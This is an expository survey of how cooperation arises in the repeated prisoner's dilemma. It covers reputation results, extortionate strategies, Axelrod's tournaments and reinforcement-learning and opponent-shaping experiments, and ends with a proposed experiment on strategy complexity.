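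The baker's record helps only if people can see it. If customers could judge the bread only after buying it, wary customers who stayed away would learn nothing about it. Levine and Fudenberg modify their theorem for games in which players don't move simultaneously, because different strategies may then look the same to an observer.

This theorem does little for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A partner who plays only once will defect against any leader, so the leader's best fixed action is also to defect. Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues point out in *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent* (1996) that tit-for-tat is a better commitment against a partner who cares about the future. But such a partner has to learn how the leader responds to moves the partner may never make.

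If a leader tries to build a reputation for tit-for-tat with a partner who always defects, the leader will defect from the second round on, just as a player who always defects would. The partner therefore never discovers that cooperating would lead the leader to cooperate. It may also suspect that the leader would respond to a move other than defection by leaving it worse off than it is now, and it has no evidence against this because it has never tried one.

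For this reason, the guarantee is much weaker when both sides are long-lived. Celentani and colleagues discuss a 1993 result by Schmidt that guarantees the patient player at least what it could get by committing to the action that most limits its opponent's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma that action is defection, so the result guarantees only the payoff from mutual defection.

Their own theorem shows that reputation becomes powerful again if each intended move has some chance of coming out as the opposite one. Because of these mistakes, every reward and punishment occasionally occurs, and the partner learns about all of them. The leader can then build a reputation for any strategy with limited memory, provided that the partner initially gives that strategy some probability. If the partner is patient and the leader is much more patient, the leader gets close to the highest payoff that still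 leaves the partner at least as well off as the partner could guarantee on its own.

That is far from an equal split. In their example, mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and if only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. With a 5% chance of error, two players who always try to cooperate average 0.95 each. Under the theorem, a patient enough leader can average about 1.4. It can do this by alternating between cooperation and defection while the partner always cooperates. The partner then averages 0.05, the same as it could get by always defecting. Reputation can thus make the leader much like Axelrod's bully.

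The unequal patience in this model can represent a leader who meets many partners, all of whom can see its record, and who therefore has more at stake in its reputation than any partner has in a single relationship. If errors are rare, the leader must be very patient, because the partner seldom sees the responses it has to learn. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2015), a survey of long-lived players who face short-lived ones, adds that the guaranteed payoff eventually stops holding when opponents observe actions only imperfectly.

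### Announcing the next move

A leader could also commit to its next move and reveal only that. This removes some strategic uncertainty without requiring trust. In the example with payoffs of 120, 75, 30 and 15, the follower risked losing 15 points by cooperating with a defector. If it sees the leader's first move before choosing its own, it can tell grim trigger from always defect and avoid the loss. The threshold for cooperation then falls from 0.571 to 0.5.

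Seeing the leader's move doesn't show the follower how the leader would respond to a defection, and the follower might use the information to exploit the leader. *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity* (LaPorte, Pracher and Pal, 2026) studies whether an equilibrium of the ordinary repeated game remains an equilibrium when one player sees the other's move in advance.

If both strategies are deterministic, announcing a move adds nothing, because anyone who knows the strategy and the history of play can already predict the move. An announcement can add information when a strategy is random. Generous tit-for-tat, for example, forgives a defection with a certain probability, and a follower who sees whether it will forgive can choose its own move accordingly.

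LaPorte and colleagues prove that six major classes of equilibria in which strategies remember one round are nevertheless stable. Checking a pair of such strategies requires testing only four replies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the leader's current move, and do the opposite. They also give counterexamples with longer memories or more than two possible actions. In the two-action game, a leader with a short memory can usually reveal its moves without making cooperation easier to exploit.

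### Clear terms and unequal shares

Axelrod's bully needed three states and a permanent punishment to take most of the gains. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can do something similar while remembering only the last round. Their extortionate strategies fix the ratio between the two players' gains over mutual defection. With Axelrod's payoffs and an extortion factor of 3, the long-run average scores satisfy

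extorter's score − 1 = 3 × (partner's score − 1),

whatever the partner does. One strategy that enforces this uses the following probabilities:

| Result of the last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Suppose the partner cooperates in every round, and let *c* be the share of rounds in which the extorter cooperates. In the long run, *c* = (11/13)*c* + (7/26)(1 − *c*), so *c* = 7/11. The partner gets 3 points when the extorter cooperates and 0 when it defects, averaging 21/11, or about 1.91. The extorter gets 3 points when it cooperates and 5 when it defects, averaging 41/11, or about 3.73. Their gains over mutual defection are 0.91 and 2.73, which is the promised ratio of one to three.

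The partner can do no better than this. Each extra point it earns brings the extorter three more, so any attempt to hurt the extorter also hurts the partner. Higher factors shift more of the gains to the extorter and weaken the partner's incentive to cooperate:

| Extortion factor | Extorter | Fully cooperative partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 5.75 |
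| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 5.53 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 5.44 |

Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with a factor of 1. Its fairness therefore doesn't follow from its short memory or from tying one player's score to the other's.

Press and Dyson simulated a partner that repeatedly makes small changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its own score. Against an extorter with an extortion factor of 5, the partner ended up cooperating fully in every run. Such a learner comes to cooperate on the extorter's terms because it responds only to its own score.

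A partner who thinks the extorter might change its strategy can refuse to cooperate, giving up some points now in the hope of a lower factor later. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusing can't work if the extorter has fixed its strategy for good, so the partner has less to gain by resisting when the announcement is more binding.

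An announcement might be especially useful to an extorter, because its moves look partly random. A partner who sees only the moves may need many rounds to notice that cooperating more raises its own average payoff, and may meanwhile mistake the extorter for the unresponsive player Axelrod warned about. A partner who believes the announcement knows the terms at once, so cooperation can start sooner, though the partner still gains only a third as much as the extorter.

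A partner can also fully understand a rule and still have no selfish reason to prefer cooperation. Press and Dyson show that a player can fix the other's long-run score anywhere between 1 and 3. For example, if the player cooperates with probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 after the four results, in the order of the table above, the partner averages exactly 2 points whatever it does.

Announcements can also fail when both players try to lead. Farrell and Rabin describe a couple who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If each announces their own favourite, they still don't know where to go, even though either announcement would have been credible alone. Two players who both commit to an extortion factor of 3 do worse, averaging 1 point each, the same as for mutual defection. Each one's gain over mutual defection would have to be three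 times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero.

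## Computer tournaments and evolutionary simulations

The argument that clear strategies are easier to learn to cooperate with began in a computer tournament. Tournaments are not well suited to studying learning, however, because most of the dozens of programs that play each other follow a fixed rule regardless of their opponent.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports on a computer tournament with entrants recruited mainly from experts in game theory. Axelrod received 14 entries and added a program that moved at random. Each program played five games of 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. Steady cooperation would have earned each player 600 points a game, and steady defection 200. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won with the highest average score, 504.5 points. An entry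 by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi came second with 500.4.

*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the second tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries. All the entrants had read Axelrod's analysis of the first. The games now ended at random and averaged 151 rounds, so steady mutual cooperation was worth 453 points. Anyone could have submitted tit-for-tat, but only Rapoport did, and it won again with 434.7 points to the runner-up's 433.9.

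One lesson Axelrod drew was "don't be too clever". The more sophisticated entries did no better than the simple ones. Some built elaborate but inaccurate models of their opponents, for instance by treating a single trial defection as proof that the other side would never cooperate. They also failed to account for the opponent's reactions to their own moves.

Axelrod also calls grim trigger "clever", although it needs only two states, so he doesn't simply mean complex. James Friedman's grim trigger came seventh in the first tournament and 52nd of 63 in the second. Against TESTER, which defects once and then apologises, it averaged 158 points, while tit-for-tat averaged 452.

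Program length, a rough measure of simplicity, predicted very little about how well an entry ranked. Tit-for-tat was the shortest entry in the first tournament, at four lines, but a five-line program finished 12th, and two six-line programs finished eighth and 11th. In the second tournament, a 77-line program came third and a 112-line program eighth, while two six-line programs came 54th and 57th. Axelrod found no significant advantage for short or long programs.

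The five-line program, JOSS, played tit-for-tat, except that it defected 10% of the time after its opponent cooperated. In a sample game between JOSS and tit-for-tat, JOSS's first such defection, in round 6, set off alternating retaliation. A second, in round 25, led to mutual defection for the rest of the game, and they finished with 236 and 241 points.

Being "nice", Axelrod's word for never defecting first, predicted success. In the second tournament, 14 of the top 15 programs were nice, compared with one of the bottom 15. Axelrod could measure niceness directly from the programs, but he had no such measure of clarity. He inferred that clarity was important from the fact that the winner was easy to understand.

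Later summaries of Axelrod's lessons often replace clarity with simplicity. *A new preprint* (2025), a blog post by a maintainer of a software library for computer tournaments, gives the fifth lesson as "Be simple (easy to understand)".

### The entry that learned

A strategy's clarity can help only against an opponent that learns how it behaves. In the first tournament, the clearest example of such an opponent was a program by Leslie Downing, which estimated how the other player responded to its moves and then chose the moves with the best expected long-run score. It began with the pessimistic assumption that the other player would not respond to its moves at all.

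These are some of its results. Steady cooperation would have given each side 600.

| Opponent | Lines of code | Opponent's score | Downing's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 4 | 597 | 597 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 41 | 601 | 591 |
| JOSS | 5 | 634 | 540 |
| Feld | 6 | 704 | 436 |
| Nydegger | 23 | 158 | 398 |
| Grim trigger | 13 | 207 | 202 |
| Itself | 33 | 202 | 202 |

When Downing's program played tit-for-tat, each lost only three points, as they would if the program defected twice at the start and then cooperated steadily. Against grim trigger, its early defections lost it the benefits of cooperation for almost the whole game. Two copies of the program hardly cooperated, because each treated the other as unresponsive.

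This pairing also decided who won the tournament. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, point out that the ranking of the eight nice programs depended largely on two "kingmakers", one of them Downing's. Leaving out all games against Downing's program lowers tit-for-tat's average score to 498 and puts Rudy Nydegger's program first with 509.

So tit-for-tat owed its first victory to Downing's program, a learner that quickly came to cooperate with it. This supports Axelrod's account, but it is only one learner, and other results in the table fit the account less well. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program was ten times as long as tit-for-tat and did just as well with Downing's. The short programs JOSS and Feld did even better with Downing's by taking a larger share of the points.

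Downing's failure elsewhere was not clearly due to a lack of cleverness either. Axelrod found that the program would have won by a large margin if it had initially assumed that its opponents were responsive. Its method was sound enough for that field, but its starting assumption was bad. This fits the theory of learning, in which how quickly a follower learns depends heavily on which strategies it considers possible.

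Three programs based on a more optimistic version entered the second tournament, and all finished in the bottom half. TESTER exploited them by defecting every other round. Because TESTER cooperated slightly more than half the time after they cooperated, they calculated that it was worth cooperating with, and never retaliated in the way that would have made it stop.

A proper test of clarity would pit many learners against strategies that are equally nice, retaliatory and forgiving but differ in how easily an opponent can recognise them. Neither tournament did this. (Crandall and colleagues' later comparison of 25 algorithms did include many that learn.)

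### How much depends on the format?

Axelrod checked whether tit-for-tat had won only because of the mix of opponents. He made six variants of the second tournament, each giving five times the weight to one part of the field. Tit-for-tat won five and came second in the sixth.

He also simulated a series of future tournaments in which each program's number of copies grew or shrank in proportion to its score. Tit-for-tat again did best. Paul Harrington's program, the only one in the top 15 that was not nice, did well at first by scoring highly against weak entries. As those disappeared, it had fewer opponents to exploit and eventually died out too.

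Rapoport and colleagues changed the format of the first tournament instead. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the winners meeting in a final, and used the original scores to work out the result for all 756,756 possible groupings. Tit-for-tat won 11% of them. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%, and one by William Stein and Amnon Rapoport won 24.8%. (Amnon Rapoport is also an author of the reanalysis. Anatol Rapoport, who submitted tit-for-tat, is a different person.)

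The margins behind these percentages are tiny. Each of the two programs beat tit-for-tat by 600 points to 595, exactly the scores that cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two would produce. In a final between nice programs, those few points are enough to win. This trick requires a known last round, so we can learn little from it about how to start cooperation in an open-ended game.

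Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by how many opponents they outscored. Tit-for-tat came last because it can never outscore an opponent. But counting wins turns the game into a contest where one player can win only if the other loses, and a player who always defects can never lose. The ranking is a fair objection to calling tit-for-tat "best", but it has little to do with cooperation.

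Their objection to the payoffs is more serious. They suggest that tit-for-tat might not win if defecting alone scored 200 points and cooperating alone scored −200, with 1 point for mutual cooperation and −1 for mutual defection. With these numbers, a single defection against tit-for-tat gains 199 points at once and loses 201 in the next round, so steady cooperation is the best reply only if *w* is above 0.99.

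### Programs trained to win

Entrants in Axelrod's tournaments had to guess which strategies they would face. Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used automatic search to find strategies that scored well against a large library of known opponents. These trained strategies included finite automata, lookup tables and neural networks. They took the top places in a tournament that also included extortionate strategies of the type Press and Dyson described, none of which ranked near the top.

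In *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) then ran 45,686 tournaments, each with a random selection from 195 strategies. They recorded each strategy's rank from 0 (first place) to 1 (last). The table gives the median rank of a few strategies in noise-free tournaments with a fixed number of rounds.

| Strategy | Median rank |
|---|---|
| Trained hidden Markov model, 5 states | 0.007 |
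| Trained automaton, 16 states | 0.010 |
| Trained automaton, 4 states | 0.049 |
| Trained strategy that remembers one round | 0.050 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.34 |

Tit-for-tat typically finished behind a third of the field. Ten of the 15 best strategies were trained strategies from Harper and colleagues' work. The 2024 version of the study, which Marc Harper joined as an author, lists "be clever" among the properties of successful strategies, in direct contrast to Axelrod's advice.

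Clever programs therefore did badly in Axelrod's tournaments when they made wrong assumptions about their opponents, not simply because they were clever. Training removes much of that risk. The comparison favours the trained strategies, though, because they had practised against many of the same opponents, and Glynatsi and Knight note that one would expect them to do well in this setting. It doesn't show how they would do against unfamiliar opponents or people.

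Training can also produce a simple strategy, such as the one that remembers only the previous round, as tit-for-tat does. In a sample tournament, this strategy always cooperated after mutual cooperation, cooperated about half the time after only its opponent had defected, and never cooperated after only it had defected. It is nice and fairly forgiving, but it keeps exploiting an opponent who doesn't retaliate. An opponent would also need longer to learn it than to learn tit-for-tat, because some of its moves are random.

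### The effect of noise

Axelrod reran his first tournament, giving players a 1% chance of misreading each of their opponent's moves. Cooperation fell, but tit-for-tat still won. After one error, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until another error restores cooperation or leaves them both defecting. In a long enough game, each of the four possible outcomes occurs a quarter of the time, and the players average 2.25 points a round. Other programs in the tournament were less forgiving and recovered even less often.

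More noise makes tit-for-tat harder to read and gives the opponent less reason to cooperate with it. Suppose each intended move has some chance of coming out as its opposite. The long-run averages for an opponent of tit-for-tat are:

| Chance of error | Opponent always tries to cooperate | Opponent always tries to defect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 2.96 | 1.07 |
| 25% | 2.28 | 2.16 |

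At 25% noise, a learner would need a great many rounds to notice that cooperation earns a slightly higher payoff, and if the learner substantially discounts future payoffs, cooperation might have no advantage.

In Glynatsi and Knight's noisy tournaments, the error rate could range from 0 to 100%. Above 50%, a strategy mostly does the reverse of what its designer intended, so their ranking of all noisy tournaments is hard to interpret. In the 5,661 tournaments with error rates below 50%, grim trigger had a median rank of 0.067 and always defect 0.089, and both were among the top 15. Both are among the simplest strategies, but neither does much to sustain cooperation when errors are common. An error soon sets off grim trigger's permanent defection.

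Short games also favour defectors. In tournaments where each game had a chance of ending after every round, Always Defect had the second-best median rank of all 195 strategies. When that chance was below 10%, defecting strategies no longer dominated the top places.

### Seeing the other player's move

Programs in these tournaments choose their moves at the same time. Unakafov, Schultze and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games*, simulated evolving populations in which players had some chance of seeing their partner's current move before choosing their own. Even a small chance substantially changed which strategies succeeded.

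At moderate visibility, the most successful strategies were tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. At high visibility, a strategy that Unakafov and colleagues call Leader-Follower took over. Visibility reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and increased it in a coordination game, where the players want to act together but disagree about how.

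So greater openness does not always help. But the simulations don't test the effect of announcing a rule, because a player who sees a move learns only what the partner is doing now, not how the partner would respond to a defection. In tournaments of programs that read each other's code, players can see the rule itself.

### Scores and speed

Players can also use their moves to identify themselves. In a 2004 tournament marking the 20th anniversary of Axelrod's, a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that recognised one another and then colluded to raise one member's score. The team's programs took the top three places. Their signal was useful because teammates could read it, and the collusion divided the points very unequally.

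Glynatsi and Knight found that the best predictor of a strategy's rank was how often it cooperated compared with the other strategies. In standard tournaments, strategies did well by cooperating about as often as the median strategy, and in tournaments with a random ending, by cooperating only about a tenth as often. These results don't show how quickly opponents understood a strategy, and most opponents were not trying to understand it.

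It is rarely possible to tell from a total score when cooperation began. Downing's 597 points against tit-for-tat are an exception. Each side finished three points short of the 600 it would have earned from constant mutual cooperation, so at most six rounds passed without it. Nydegger's program scored 433 against James Graaskamp's 462 in the same tournament, which could have resulted from a slow start, an early agreement that later broke down, or many other histories.

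## Experiments with learning algorithms

Machine-learning researchers have run experiments with players that, unlike those in the tournaments, start out knowing nothing and learn from thousands of rounds of play. In the simplest experiments, only one player learns and the other follows a fixed rule.

### How Q-learning works

The usual learner in this research is Q-learning, a standard algorithm for decision problems. It keeps an estimate for each move in each situation it can tell apart. The estimate stands for the points the learner can expect if it makes that move and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rounds counting for less. After each round, the learner adds the points it has just scored to the discounted value of its best move in the next situation, and shifts the old estimate part of the way towards this sum. In Littman and Stone's experiments the discount is 0.9 and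 each shift covers a tenth of the distance:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × (points + 0.9 × best estimate in the next situation)

The learner then picks the move with the highest estimate, except in the tenth of rounds when it chooses at random.

For a learner that remembers its own last move, the correct estimates against tit-for-tat, with Axelrod's payoffs, are:

| Learner's last move | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
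|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 30 | 29.3 |
| Defected | 27 | 25.3 |

Cooperating is better in both situations, though by less than a point in the first.

The estimates approach these values slowly. If they start at zero and the learner always cooperates, the estimate in the top left corner moves 1% of the remaining distance to 30 each round. It takes 69 rounds to reach 15 and about 230 to reach 27. Four rounds are enough to try every move in both of tit-for-tat's states, so most of the delay comes from the learner's small steps. Larger steps would be faster, but the estimates would fluctuate whenever an opponent's moves were partly random.

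### Godfather, Bully and the learner's memory

Littman and Stone tested two learners, one of which remembers its own last move. The other has no memory, so it keeps only two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. They paired these learners with two leaders, Godfather and Bully, whose rules apply to many games besides the prisoner's dilemma.

Godfather looks for a pair of moves that gives both players more than their security level, which is the payoff a player can guarantee whatever the other does. It plays its half of the pair. If the other player doesn't play theirs, Godfather spends the next round holding that player to their security level. In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather is tit-for-tat.

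Bully has only one state. It assumes that the other player will make the best one-round reply to whatever it does, picks the move that pays it most on that assumption, and repeats it forever. In the prisoner's dilemma it always defects. (Axelrod's bully is a different strategy.)

Each pair played 30,000 rounds, and Littman and Stone averaged the scores over the last 5,000. They repeated every experiment 100 times. In the prisoner's dilemma, the leaders and learners in the first column scored:

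| Player | Against a learner without memory | Against a learner with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Godfather | 1.383 | 2.947 |
| Bully | 1.202 | 1.198 |
| Learner of the same kind | 1.179 | 1.204 |

Godfather averaged 2.947, almost exactly what tit-for-tat would average against a partner that defects only at random, in 5% of rounds. The learner with memory had therefore learned to cooperate as fully as its random experimenting allowed.

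The learner without memory fails because tit-for-tat's punishment arrives a round late. Suppose the learner has been cooperating and then defects at random. It gets 5 points, which raises its estimate for defecting. In the next round it cooperates again, but tit-for-tat retaliates and the learner gets 0, which lowers its estimate for cooperating. The defection caused both results, but only the 5 counts towards the learner's estimate for defecting. The learner with memory records that the 0 came after a defection, and the low value of that situation then lowers its estimate for defecting.

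The score of 1.383 varied widely between runs. Stone and Littman explain in *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games* that Godfather induced the memoryless learner to cooperate for short periods.

*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) had already tested a wider range of Q-learners. The learners differed in how much history they received, whether they stored it in a table or a neural network, and how long they kept exploring. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat.

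These results support the claim that learners can come to cooperate with a simple, responsive strategy. But Littman and Stone's scores leave out the first 25,000 rounds, so they measure only the final level of cooperation. A learner that started cooperating in round 500 would score the same as one that started in round 24,000.

### A simpler leader, a smaller share

Littman and Stone also used the game of chicken. In their version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3.5 and the cooperator 1.5. Bully always defects, so the best reply to it is to cooperate, which earns 1.5 points instead of 1.

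The averages below are for the learner with memory. Littman and Stone report the leader's score. The learner's score follows from the payoffs and how often the learner moves at random.

| Leader | Leader's average | Learner's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godfather | 2.95 | 2.95 | 5.90 |
| Bully | 3.37 | 1.47 | 4.85 |

Neither Bully nor the learner facing it needs memory. The memoryless learner gave in to Bully as completely as the other learner did, although Godfather did slightly worse with the memoryless learner. Bully, the simplest leader, was therefore the easiest to learn from, and both learners learned to accept the smaller share of an unequal payoff.

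This stubbornness works only if the other player gives way. Two Bullies would defect forever and get 1 point each, while two Godfathers would cooperate. A learner might also protect itself by seeming unable to learn, since a leader has no reason to threaten someone who won't understand the threat. Stone and Littman describe the result as a second game of chicken, in which each player pretends to be stupid and waits for the other to adapt.

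A simple leader can also help both sides, as Littman and Stone's assurance game shows. This is a stag hunt with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 2 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Bully cooperates in every round of this game, and a learner's best reply is to cooperate too. Bully averaged 2.85 with each of the two learners. Godfather averaged 2.81 with the learner that had memory but only 1.39 with the one that didn't, because that learner couldn't connect Godfather's threat to defect with its own last move. The threat wasn't needed anyway, since steady cooperation was enough to make cooperating the best reply.

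### When responses are slow and random

Tit-for-tat responds to every move immediately. In *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, Compte (2023) tested a memoryless Q-learner against a version of tit-for-tat that also has two states but responds slowly and partly by chance. When friendly, it has a 5% chance of turning hostile after the learner defects and a 1% chance after the learner cooperates. When hostile, it has a 5% chance of turning friendly again each time the learner cooperates.

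In the variant closest to the prisoner's dilemma, the learner gets 2 points for cooperating and 2.5 for defecting when the leader is friendly, and 0.5 and 1 when the leader is hostile. A learner that always cooperates keeps the leader friendly five-sixths of the time and averages 1.75 points a round. If it always defects, its average eventually falls to 1.

Compte tried 12 combinations of learning speed and rate of experimenting. Over the last 80,000 of 100,000 rounds, the learner averaged between 1.07 and 1.26 points, well short of 1.75 in every case. Learning faster and experimenting more helped it escape from long spells of defection, but also made it stop cooperating as soon as the leader next turned hostile.

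Giving this learner a memory of its own last move probably wouldn't be enough. One defection raises the chance of hostility by only four percentage points, so the learner would need a great many rounds to detect the effect. A strategy can therefore be as simple as tit-for-tat and still be very hard to infer from play.

### When both players learn

If the partner is also learning, the follower has no fixed rule to discover. Sandholm and Crites found that their Q-learners had much more trouble playing each other than playing tit-for-tat. The learners did best with longer histories, lookup tables for memory and longer periods of experimenting. In Littman and Stone's runs, two learners with memory averaged about 1.2 points, barely more than if they had intended to defect in every round.

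Compte simulated pairs of memoryless learners playing a prisoner's dilemma for 10,000 rounds, starting them with slightly higher estimates for defecting than for cooperating. With the learning speed and rate of experimenting that Littman and Stone used, no pair escaped from mutual defection. When each update moved an estimate half of the way towards the latest result, instead of a tenth, 92% of pairs escaped at some point. But the cooperation didn't last, and both players cooperated in only about 16% of all rounds.

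These learners have trouble leaving mutual defection because they have to try cooperation at the same time. A player who tries it alone scores badly and rewards the partner for defecting. If each cooperates at random in 5% of rounds, they cooperate in the same round about once every 400 rounds. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the round after any cooperative move, so a learner playing against it and experimenting at the same rate would see a response about once every 20 rounds.

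Two learners can understand each other more easily if neither changes strategy for a while. Meylahn and Janssen (2021), in *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games*, studied pairs that keep their strategies fixed during a long batch of rounds and then both update. During each batch, each learner acts as a temporary leader while the other gathers data. There are 256 possible pairs of deterministic strategies that remember only the last round, and they calculated which of these could be resting points, where neither player would change strategy. Learning may still not settle, because both players update at once. Each adapts to a strategy that the other is about to drop, so the pair can cycle.

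*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) shows that lack of information isn't the only obstacle. The players in this study also use strategies that depend only on the previous round, but these can include random moves. From time to time, a player considers a slightly different strategy and compares both strategies' long-run payoffs against the partner's current strategy. A "selfish" learner switches whenever its own payoff would rise. The simulation calculates these payoffs exactly, so the learner doesn't have to guess how the partner would respond.

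McAvoy and colleagues started 100,000 pairs of selfish learners with random strategies in a prisoner's dilemma where a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2. Only about 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and the great majority ended in mutual defection. Each learner could find ways to improve its score against its partner's current strategy, but this usually led to defection because neither strategy gave the other learner enough incentive to cooperate.

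Replacing one of the selfish learners changed the outcome in most pairs. The replacement aims to raise the two players' combined payoff when their scores are close, and to reduce the gap when one is well ahead. Starting from mutual defection, it begins to cooperate now and then, which somewhat lowers its own payoff. Eventually it finds a strategy that cooperates mainly in return for cooperation, and the selfish partner follows. The replacement's strategy is short, with one probability for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. But it changes during the process, so the partner isn't learning a single rule announced or fixed at the start.

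### Agents that shape each other's learning

Littman and Stone wrote their leaders' rules by hand. Later researchers have tried to build agents that discover for themselves how to influence a learner, an approach they call opponent shaping.

The best-known early method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. An ordinary learner changes its strategy to score more against the opponent's current strategy. A LOLA agent also calculates how its change will affect the opponent's next update. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), by Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, notes that two LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat with each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat is a simple strategy, but to find it with this more complex method, each agent needed a model of how the other learned.

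Model-Free Opponent Shaping, a 2022 method, does not use this model. It observes and tries to influence the opponent's entire learning process, searching for behaviour that produces good results after many of the opponent's updates. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) gave agents long records of play in which they could detect signs of the other side's learning.

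Meulemans and colleagues also explained how such agents come to cooperate. An ordinary learner, which simply follows its own payoff, can be extorted by the kind of strategy Press and Dyson described, and an agent that takes this into account learns to extort it. When two extorters meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, until both cooperate. The agents need to meet ordinary learners as well as each other, because they learn from playing ordinary learners that steering a partner gives a higher payoff than mutual defection.

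Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found the same process in agents without a mechanism designed for shaping. Their agents are neural networks that take in the whole history of a 100-round game. An agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against opponents that follow randomly chosen rules based only on the previous round. It has to work out from the moves which kind of opponent it faces.

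The network therefore learns at two speeds. During a game, its weights stay fixed but its behaviour adapts to the opponent, which researchers call in-context learning. Between games, training adjusts the weights. Agents trained with either of two algorithms ended up cooperating with each other.

Weis and colleagues then tested the explanation in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against opponents with random fixed rules. It learned to find a good reply within a single game.
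2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, using its habit of adapting.
3. They let two extorters train against each other. With one algorithm they came to cooperate. With the other they started to cooperate, but some pairs later fell back into defection.

In the second stage, one algorithm produced a fairly regular extortion strategy that averaged about 0.9 points a round, in a game where mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point. The other produced an irregular and apparently complex strategy that averaged about 1.25, though Weis and colleagues point out that the learner it played against may simply have been easier to exploit.

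The agents needed a lot of training to learn to cooperate. With the first algorithm, they learned in 30 phases of 20,000 games each, or 60 million rounds, after preparatory training on another 200,000 games between random players. In the eighth phase, after at least 140,000 of these games, they still hadn't settled on cooperation. They typically began a game by trying to extort each other and cooperated more as it went on. A trained agent can adapt to an unfamiliar partner in well under 100 rounds, but only because of this earlier training.

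Weis and colleagues also tried telling the agents whom they were playing. Each agent received the exact probabilities used by any fixed-rule opponent, or a row of zeros if the opponent was another learner. These agents ended in mutual defection. They no longer had to work out an opponent's strategy from its moves, so they had no reason to become adaptable players whom a partner could steer towards cooperation. This result counts against the view that more information about a partner must help. But it doesn't test the kind of announced strategy that Axelrod's argument suggests, because learners who met were told only that the other was a learner, not what its strategy was.

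Clifton and Riché's *Towards cooperation in learning games* describes a much more deliberate teacher, "learning tit-for-tat", which applies tit-for-tat to the way its partner learns. The agent learns one policy that maximises the two players' combined score and another that punishes. It also keeps two models of its partner, one assuming that the partner is learning to cooperate and one making no such assumption. After every 20-round episode, a statistical test compares how well the two models fit the partner's moves. If the cooperative model fits too badly, the agent punishes the partner for an episode.

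This strategy rests on a familiar idea but is far from simple to carry out. Two agents using it learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, in runs of more than 3,000 episodes, or 60,000 rounds. They also cooperated with an opponent that knew the test and tried to defect without failing it.

In Clifton and Riché's learning tit-for-tat, an agent can also announce that it is punishing, and its partner then neither retaliates nor treats the punishment as evidence of a selfish strategy. This should prevent the alternating retaliation that a single mistake sets off between two ordinary tit-for-tat players. But Clifton and Riché build the announcement into the design, so their results don't show how much more slowly agents would learn to cooperate without it.

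### How to test simplicity by itself

None of these experiments tests how the complexity of the leader's strategy, with its payoffs held fixed, affects how long the follower takes to cooperate. Sandholm and Crites varied the learner's memory, and Littman and Stone's leaders differed in the bargain they offered as well as in their number of states.

A small version of such an experiment could give the follower two ways to cooperate, A and B, with identical payoffs for both players, as well as the option to defect. The leader plays tit-for-tat, but in each round it accepts only one of the two and treats the other as a defection, following a repeating pattern. With a pattern of length one, it always accepts A, while with a pattern of length eight, it might accept A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B.

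The number of states rises from 2 to 16, but a follower who knows the pattern earns 3 points a round in both cases. A wrong move always brings one round of retaliation, and a right one always ends it. All followers should have enough memory for the longest pattern, or the experiment would only repeat the failure of Littman and Stone's memoryless learner. The main measure would be the number of rounds before the follower makes the right move in, say, 90 of the next 100. The final rate of cooperation and each side's score should be recorded separately.

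A follower that knows the pattern's length and never defects provides a minimum to compare this with. It has to guess once at each position, and the leader's next move shows whether the guess was right. On average it makes half a mistake with the short pattern and four with the long one, all in the first pass. Q-learners would take longer, and the experiment would show whether their delay grows in proportion to the pattern's length or much faster.

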